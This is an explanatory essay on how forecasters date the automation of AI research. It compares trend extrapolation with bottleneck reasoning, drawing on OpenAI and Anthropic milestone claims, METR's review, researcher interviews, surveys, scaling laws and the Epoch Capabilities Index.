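# Trend extrapolation and bottleneck reasoning in forecasts of automated AI research

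## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

In automated AI research, AI systems develop other AI systems, taking over the work that research staff at AI companies do now. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already give part of this work to their own models. The date when AI takes over the rest matters because of a possible feedback loop, in which a system that does AI research well could help build one that does it better. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which years of progress take months or less. They think this is possible, based on evidence they call preliminary and mixed.

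Forecasters use two methods to estimate when AI research will be automated. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to a measured series and assume that its growth will continue. In bottleneck reasoning, they identify an ability or input that automation requires and ask whether anything under way will supply it. The two methods can give dates many years apart. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some of it arises because forecasters have different events in mind.

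### The steps of AI research

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model gets better at arithmetic when it trains on corrected versions of its own mistakes. Choosing that question over others is a step in the research. She then designs an experiment, deciding which model to use, how long to train it, and how to set up a comparison copy that trains for just as long on ordinary text. Someone writes the code that collects the mistakes, trains both copies and scores them. Someone runs it, perhaps on hundreds of chips, and watches for crashes. The copy trained on corrections scores two points higher, and she has to judge whether the gain is real, noise, or a sign that test questions leaked into the training text. Then she decides whether to do a larger run, try a different experiment, or stop there.

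Published breakdowns divide the work in slightly different ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including the coding), running them, and analysing the results. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a finer list. It has six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong.

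Evidence about these steps is uneven. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models, mostly cover software engineering and have much less on finding and ranking ideas. One benchmark that does involve research is CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation within fifteen months, meaning that scores were too near the ceiling to tell models apart. Anthropic reasonably calls reproduction a prerequisite for original research, but a model can reach the top of CORE-Bench without choosing a research question.

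### The milestones

An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI developer's staff. In the arithmetic example, it would write and debug all the code, while the researcher would still pick the question and judge the two-point gain. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes a similar system called a "superhuman coder".

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Besides coding, the system may run experiments and write up the results, but only within a task that a person has defined.

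An automated AI researcher can also choose, run and judge research projects without human direction. OpenAI uses the same phrase for its March 2028 goal, but describes a system that works "under human supervision". Supervision could mean anything from a monthly review to a person approving every experiment, so OpenAI could announce that it had met its goal on time when a stricter reader would say it had not. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop that the Georgetown University policy centre held in July 2025, uses a looser definition. It counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research as "AI R&D automation", which by that standard has already happened.

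Forecasts of different milestones therefore can't be compared directly. A person who expects an automated coder in 2027 and a person who expects an automated AI researcher in 2035 may not disagree at all. To convert one date into the other, a forecaster has to estimate how hard the remaining steps are and how much faster people will get through them once coding takes no time. Similar dates can also refer to different milestones. Chan, Winter and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems will do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, within a few months of OpenAI's target. But a system could complete a six-month project without being able to choose one that a competent researcher would think worth starting.

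### Where the milestones stand

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* stated that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached the research intern milestone. Most of the supporting data measure how much OpenAI uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend a workday on something a person would have done in an hour or skipped.

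The success rates bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review tasks that its researchers had given to agents, limited to those where the classifier could find a true outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and more complex tasks needed more steering. This is consistent with the claim, because OpenAI's definition includes the words "under human direction", but it shows that the direction needed can be substantial, especially for tasks of several days. The post also gives no threshold for qualifying as an intern, so an outsider cannot repeat the judgement.

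Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. In terms of the arithmetic experiment, agents now work on the middle steps of the process, while people still handle the first and last steps.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research in which Claude has reached a given degree of independence. The scale for independence comes from Epoch AI, which rates each research task from 0 to 5.

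| Level | Division of labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI plays no part |
| 1 | AI is occasionally handy, for look-ups or polishing text, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
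| 5, "autonomous" | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index rated Claude at the "leads" level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. No measured area had reached level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the system finding a problem, devising, building and testing a solution, and deploying it with no person involved.

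The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. These records contain less about a decision that two senior researchers reach over lunch than about a week of debugging, so they may be least complete for the steps that depend most on choice and judgement. The ratings also require judgement; Epoch AI described its own use of the scale as "quite subjective". Finally, the index counts tasks that have reached level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement could move a large share of them up to it at once, and the index would jump even though the models had improved at an ordinary pace.

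The 26% figure also doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster, or that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to an automated AI researcher. At level 4, a person still corrects and approves the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this share as work "autonomously completed" with only high-level supervision, which implies more autonomy than the scale's wording does.

Outsiders have had some chance to check the company's measurements. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. An index based on work records avoids some of these faults, but the company is still assessing itself.

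METR then spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on "well specified tasks", and attributed much of the difference to help from AI. The press report by Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, includes METR's warning that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" ones. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The best outside account from late 2026 therefore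 indicates that AI had considerably accelerated Anthropic's work, but that the company did not yet have an automated AI researcher.

### Two forms of argument

An extrapolation has three premises and a date:

1. A measured quantity has grown steadily, doubling every *d* months.
2. The growth will continue at that rate.
3. The milestone lies at level *X* of that quantity.

If the quantity stands at $Q_0$ today, at time $t_0$, the milestone arrives at

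$$T = t_0 + d \cdot \log_2 (X / Q_0).$$

If a quantity is at 10 and doubles every six months, it will reach a milestone of 80 after three doublings, or eighteen months. If the milestone is actually at 320, the wait is thirty months. A fourfold error in the level changes the wait by one year, which is why people who extrapolate fast exponential trends often worry little about the exact value of *X*. A slower rate delays the milestone more, because doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait.

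Trend extrapolation assumes that the milestone lies at some level of the measured quantity. This premise fails more often than the one critics usually attack, that growth will continue, and when it fails, the trend can continue exactly as forecast without the milestone being reached. Epoch AI calls trend extrapolation the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting and grants that it works surprisingly well, but observes that forecasters extend what is easy to measure. Some extend computing power, and then have to guess how much of it would match a top researcher. Others extend the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks behind that measure have clear criteria for success, while a working researcher may have to coordinate five projects that have none. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading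 It*, an essay on METR's original study of task length, similarly complained that readers took the study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, which its data did not show.

A language learner may make the same mistake. She knows 1,000 words of Portuguese, learns 50 more a week, and assumes that fluency takes 5,000, so she expects to be fluent in 80 weeks. She may well learn the words on schedule, but if she has never practised listening, she will still be unable to follow a conversation in a noisy café.

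Bottleneck reasoning runs as follows:

1. The milestone needs an ability or input *Y*.
2. Current systems lack *Y*.
3. Nothing under way will supply it.

Therefore the trend will stop short of the milestone. This can mean that the measured curve flattens, as it might if developers ran out of computing power, or that the curve keeps rising but models still don't reach the milestone, as might happen if they lacked research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. The argument doesn't include a date, so a forecaster who wants one has to estimate how long *Y* will take, and that estimate is often the least supported number in the forecast.

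Bottleneck reasoning usually fails at the claim that nothing under way will supply what is missing. To know that, a forecaster would have to survey everything that anyone is trying, including work inside companies that do not publish it. Training data is one example. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that, after 2028, new internet text will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress. Developers have partly got round this limit in mathematics and coding by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. It is unclear how far this method extends to fields without quick, checkable answers, so a shortage of data may still limit progress there. The premise that the milestone needs *Y* can also be wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that sums up a project's findings, which human researchers need but AI systems with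 other ways of communicating might not.

An everyday example is a new house with walls, a roof and plumbing but no electricity. The grid company hasn't said when it will connect the house, and a friend tells the owners they won't move in by Christmas. The friend is right that the house needs power and has none, but his forecast is wrong if the builder has a generator on order.

The weak premises of the two arguments concern much the same thing. A critic who denies that the milestone lies anywhere on the measured scale generally has to name an ability that the scale leaves out, and that ability is a candidate for *Y*. The dispute is then over whether AI systems will gain the missing ability as the measured one improves.

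Many forecasters use both methods, extrapolating a trend to set the date and listing bottlenecks to estimate how far it might slip. Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolate to mid-2028 and list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. Anthropic has done something similar with scenarios. In one, the trend stalls because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves or because chips and energy run short. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That argument is weaker than it looks, because past data would not show a shortage that has not yet begun to slow progress.

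The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made both arguments in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written after METR's November report. He wrote that a "naive extrapolation" leaves perhaps less than a year until full recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), and that he saw no clear bottlenecks in the way. He was extrapolating from a speed-up of about two, which has an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

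## Which researchers reason in which way

Researchers at the leading AI companies tend to extrapolate from trends, while academics more often point to abilities that AI systems still lack. The most direct evidence comes from interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The evidence is thin, though, and quite a few of the researchers it covers don't fit the pattern.

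### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers for interviews, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. Of the other five, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

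Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear, continuous path to AI systems that automate AI research, and thought incremental improvements would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several thought progress would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former company researchers had mixed views, while participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly expected major obstacles. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected scaling trends to continue until AI systems could match the labour of human AI researchers.

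One company researcher extrapolated in the way described above. METR's time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, and the researcher assumed for planning purposes that this would continue. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, was at that point perhaps five doublings away. At four months each, five doublings take 20 months, which puts the 40-hour horizon in spring 2027. The researcher had set aside the data from before 2024 as unreliable. With a doubling time of six months, which Field gives as the average since 2019, the 40-hour horizon would arrive in early 2028.

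One participant, a PhD student, used bottleneck reasoning instead. The student said that current language models can brainstorm simple ideas but could not produce the ones that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Like most bottleneck arguments, this one did not imply a date for automated AI research.

Some of the disagreement may come from participants having different milestones in mind. Field and colleagues told them that they meant AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They chose this broad definition to avoid leading people towards one scenario, but it is a much lower bar than an automated AI researcher.

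The sample also limits what the study can show about AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues did not select participants at random. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through contacts and referrals, although they asked for referrals to people who might disagree. The academics in the study had therefore probably thought more about automated AI research than most of their colleagues had. If people who take an idea seriously are more likely to work on it, the gap between companies and universities as a whole could be wider than it was among the participants.

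Sorting the answers adds more uncertainty. Field alone devised the categories for recurring themes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. For the figures, including the one on clear paths and obstacles, Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and classified the participant's position. With only seven people in one group and nine in the other, classifying a couple of them differently would noticeably change the results.

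### Obstacles that both camps name

Possible constraints on automated AI research came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power and five mentioned data, though they did not necessarily think these constraints would stop anything. Some who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw a physical limit that might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher could think of no limit except perhaps data, which they believed sets the ceiling on how far self-improvement can go.

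Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Both optimists and sceptics made this distinction, and some called the harder part creativity or research taste. The two camps therefore largely agree about what is difficult for AI systems, but disagree about whether more training of the current kind will overcome the difficulty. Field describes this as a dispute over whether paradigm-shifting ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. A rising trend should eventually reach such ideas only if the difference is one of degree.

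Two participants thought the difficulty lies in judging ideas. They said a model can easily produce a hundred research proposals but has trouble telling which three are worth a month of work. The company researcher who gave a date for the 40-hour horizon also described a threshold of this sort. This participant said AI systems must be able to evaluate and rank their own answers before they can improve themselves, and that until recently they could not. The same researcher therefore uses both bottleneck reasoning and extrapolation, and thinks the bottleneck has started to ease.

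Field and colleagues also asked participants what evidence would change their minds. The most common answer, given in eight interviews, involved coding. A professor in China suggested 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build AI models. Several people named the length of tasks that models complete. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging machine learning ideas, including ideas in areas they had not trained on, and would not be satisfied by a steady rise in task length.

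Field writes that AI systems have passed some of the suggested milestones since the interviews. His examples include top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and an agent by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly changes training code, trains a model, and decides whether to keep the change. The olympiad result is a poor example, because one participant had already cited it during the interviews. Karpathy's agent is closer to what sceptics asked for, since it judges the outcome of each experiment. But it does so only after running the experiment, and choosing a promising one beforehand is harder.

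### Why the camps might differ

Participants offered several explanations for the divide, and the simplest is selection. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, which also offer very large salaries and research budgets. Company staff would then be more optimistic than academics even if neither group had better information.

Company researchers often appeal to first-hand experience. One former employee said that people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years earlier that turned out to be wrong. If this is right, outsiders should give company researchers' forecasts extra weight. However, the four former employees had all worked inside a frontier company, and their views about the path ahead were mixed. This counts only slightly against the appeal to experience, because the group is so small and doubters may be more likely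 to leave.

Academic culture may instead encourage scepticism. University researchers remember decades of AI promises that came to nothing, and peer review rewards people for finding faults. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another academic said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being seen as a crackpot, and a company researcher thought that academics might fear for their funding. Company leaders, by contrast, encourage staff to discuss the subject. Some academics may therefore be sceptical of scenarios they have spent little time on. Participants who knew the Chinese and European research communities reported similar scepticism there.

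Sceptics pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate how close they are to automating research. This explains press releases better than it explains these interviews, because the participants spoke anonymously and could gain little by promoting their employers. Incentives can still affect what people sincerely believe, especially when they own shares in the company.

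Field also cites a 2026 open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their firms "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing such research. Companies trying only to impress investors would have little reason to ask for that, although Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The statement shows that many insiders take automation seriously, but their share is unknown because nobody counted the employees who read it and decided not to sign.

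Of these explanations, only first-hand experience involves evidence about AI. The others explain why a person might hold a view whether or not it is true, and they apply to both camps. For example, if an academic dismisses company forecasts as hype, others can dismiss the academic's doubts as a professional habit.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Researchers interviewed earlier also agreed about which steps are difficult. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one was at a start-up. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

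Part of the reason was that participants spent much of their time on code, so even partial help would save a lot of work. Code is also relatively easy to check for errors, which makes an unreliable assistant less of a problem. Choosing a research question takes much less time but affects everything that follows, since a team that picks an unimportant topic can do the rest of the project perfectly and still produce little of value.

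The participants also named specific weaknesses of AI systems at the time. Owen recorded who raised each one and who expected it to improve substantially within five years.

| Weakness | Participants who raised it | Those who also expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning over long texts or codebases | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
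| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Owen's term "deep reasoning" includes working out how one design decision will affect several connected parts of a system. "Novelty" refers to tasks far from anything in a model's training data. Both matter most for creating hypotheses and interpreting results, and nobody who raised either weakness expected it to improve substantially by 2029. That is the main reason idea generation came last. However, only two people raised each weakness, and the participants were judging GPT-4-generation models.

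The eight participants agreed much less about speed. Two expected AI agents to implement whole experiments from a plain description within five years. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks, and two expected only a modest effect on AI research. One participant thought a 20 to 50% productivity gain was very optimistic for tools that assist a researcher.

Owen then showed the participants two test tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent had to replace part of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure how well it worked. In the other, it had to fix a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight participants thought that agents capable of such work would automate a significant part of AI research. The two pessimists disagreed because they thought research depends on more open-ended problems. Owen points out that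 they may have expected much the same improvement in AI as everyone else but doubted that it would be useful. Better data on the trend would not settle this disagreement, which is about where the milestone lies on the measured scale.

Owen's five-year period ends in 2029. OpenAI announced its research intern only two years into it, which suggests, if the company's claim is right, that the two most optimistic participants judged the speed of automation better than the other six. All eight have been right so far about the order in which tasks would be automated, since people at OpenAI still choose the research questions.

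### The survey on scaling

Small groups of volunteers can show how researchers argue, but not how common each view is. In a third study, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers about bottlenecks in a scenario of fully automated AI research. The three studies together include only 38 interviews. People who want a larger sample often use a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

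Among respondents to one question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Fortune (2025) presented the result as evidence that most academics in the field agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

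This conclusion goes beyond what the survey supports. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore describe a self-selected part of the 475 respondents. Also, a third of the whole sample worked mainly outside academia.

The wording of the question matters even more. A researcher who expects AGI in five years, from larger models and two new ideas, could reasonably say that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it, and so could one who expects AGI in a century. The question was also about AGI, and an AI system might automate most AI research while remaining bad at many other kinds of intellectual work. Owen cites another survey in which over half of researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, although differently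 worded questions produced different answers. Many people could consistently give those odds and also think that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey accompanied a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, and the report is more informative than the survey about the reasons for doubt. According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. These are bottleneck arguments, and they came from a panel that included researchers at Microsoft, IBM and Sony as well as at universities.

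### Researchers who don't fit

In Field's interviews, affiliation predicted opinion only loosely. Only seven participants were current employees of frontier companies, so at least five of the 12 who expected scaling trends to continue worked elsewhere.

A professor gave one of the most confident descriptions of a clear path. This participant expected AI systems with enough computing power to search through the many choices in building and training a model, improving their own performance continually as they went, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The professor in China who suggested the 10,000-line test expected companies to remove people from research as soon as people became the slowest part of it.

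The PhD student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas still expected rapid progress. When asked about milestones, the student predicted that AI systems would find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. These views are compatible if most research progress comes from accumulating good but ordinary ideas, because AI could then speed up the field considerably before it had a groundbreaking idea.

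LeCun is an exception on the company side. When he made his argument, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the five companies whose researchers mostly told Field and colleagues that the path was clear. Fortune nevertheless contrasted him with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in an article about academics who disagree with the heads of AI companies.

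## Extending scaling curves and benchmark scores

When AI researchers argue about scaling, they are usually referring to the curves described by scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a language model's prediction error, or loss, to the model's size, the amount of training text, and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Developers can fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one.

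### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along power laws, in which every doubling of an input multiplies the result by the same factor. For a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of training text, they found

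$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of the remaining loss. Returns diminish, but very predictably. Some of the trends covered more than six orders of magnitude without a visible bend at the upper end.

This formula can't hold forever, because it implies that a large enough model would have almost no loss, and text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a floor:

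$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The term with $N$ is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with $D$ is the penalty for limited training. The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and chose the five numbers that made the formula best fit their final losses.

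Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For these figures, the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, and a total loss of 1.99. Gopher was evidently trained on too little text for its size. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would need about the same compute, since compute is roughly $6ND$, but its penalties would be 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data, for a total loss of 1.94.

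This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mostly on size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training the smaller model, Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

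The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team ran its small experiments. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, following a schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for all its models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a shorter run with its own schedule. This distorted the comparison between size and data. Many of the models were also very small, and the best size for a given computing budget does not follow a perfectly straight line. The curves still looked smooth, so a good fit did not guarantee that extrapolating from them would lead to the right advice.

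Hoffmann's fit also has problems at long range. The team used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These small differences lead to very different predictions for large models. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the first method gives 216 trillion tokens and the last gives 1,426 trillion. The confidence interval for the 0.46 estimate was also implausibly narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and challenged the reported intervals.

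### From prediction error to skill

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Forecasting automated research also requires inferring the model's skills from its loss, which is much less reliable than the scaling law itself. Kaplan and colleagues already warned about this, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without indicating which technologies will appear.

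A model that predicts text better can still score lower on some benchmark questions. Chinchilla predicted every category of text in a large test collection better than Gopher did, including mathematical text, but it did worse than Gopher on MMLU's questions about college mathematics and formal logic.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing attempts to predict task performance from loss and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), cites more encouraging work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which loss corresponded to capability across different model designs and sizes as long as the training data stayed the same. But developers change their data from one model to the next. They also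 now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and a formula for loss on ordinary text does not account for this kind of training.

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. A metric that behaves like $x^n$ can make steady progress in $x$ look like a jump, as *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarizes.

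Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the score is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who saw only the right-hand column would think that the ability had appeared from nowhere.

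Du and colleagues defended emergence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They argued that some of the smoother metrics can improve even when a model's ability does not. One of these is the Brier score, which penalises the distance between a model's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A will average 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% will score 0.75, although neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. In their experiments, some abilities stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even on continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also lists tasks where jumps remain after a change of metric,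 such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

The mirage argument probably explains many of the jumps, but not all. Forecasting automated research remains difficult whether or not it explains a particular jump. If Du and colleagues are right, a forecaster can predict when the loss will reach a given level, but can't know which level matters until some model has passed it. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smooth measure exists, but someone has to think of tracking it before the whole-task score starts to move. The whole-task score still matters most for many purposes, because a training script with one wrong line in ten may be useless.

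### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores directly instead of loss, but a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten eventually. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top. Suppose the odds of a correct answer quadruple every year. A model that starts at 50% will reach 80% after one year, 94% after two and 98% after three. The yearly gains shrink from 30 points to 14 and then 4, although the odds grow at a constant rate. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give 110% after two years.

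The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around this. It builds on the framework in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which treats every benchmark as an S-curve of the form

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of results. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models link those tests. When an easy benchmark saturates, harder ones continue to separate the best models, and the trend can go on. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

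Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines fitted the data better than one. However, the analysis rests on only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well. If it would, there may have been no distinct break.

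Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using data as of 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the others. Some of the record-setting models appear below.

| Release | Model | ECI score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
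| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

None of the models released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point. By 3 September the trend line had reached 165.3. A gap of this size is not unusual, because the record rises in steps while the trend line rises every day.

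Claude Fable 5 provides a partial test of extrapolating the earlier slope of 15.5 points a year. It came out 306 days (0.84 years) after GPT-5, so the expected record was 150 + 0.84 × 15.5, or about 163. The actual score was 162.5. The slope from before April 2024 would have given 157. This is a good result for extrapolation, though the period is short and the first four of its ten months were already in the data used to estimate the slope.

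The same arithmetic works for later dates. The newer line rises by about 14.2 points a year and stood at 150.1 when GPT-5 came out. The start of 2027 is 1.4 years after that, so the projection is 150.1 + 1.4 × 14.2, or about 170. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model on that date.

A score of 170 on Epoch AI's index would put a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody has established what score an automated AI researcher would have. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor, but concedes that the factor is hard to interpret.

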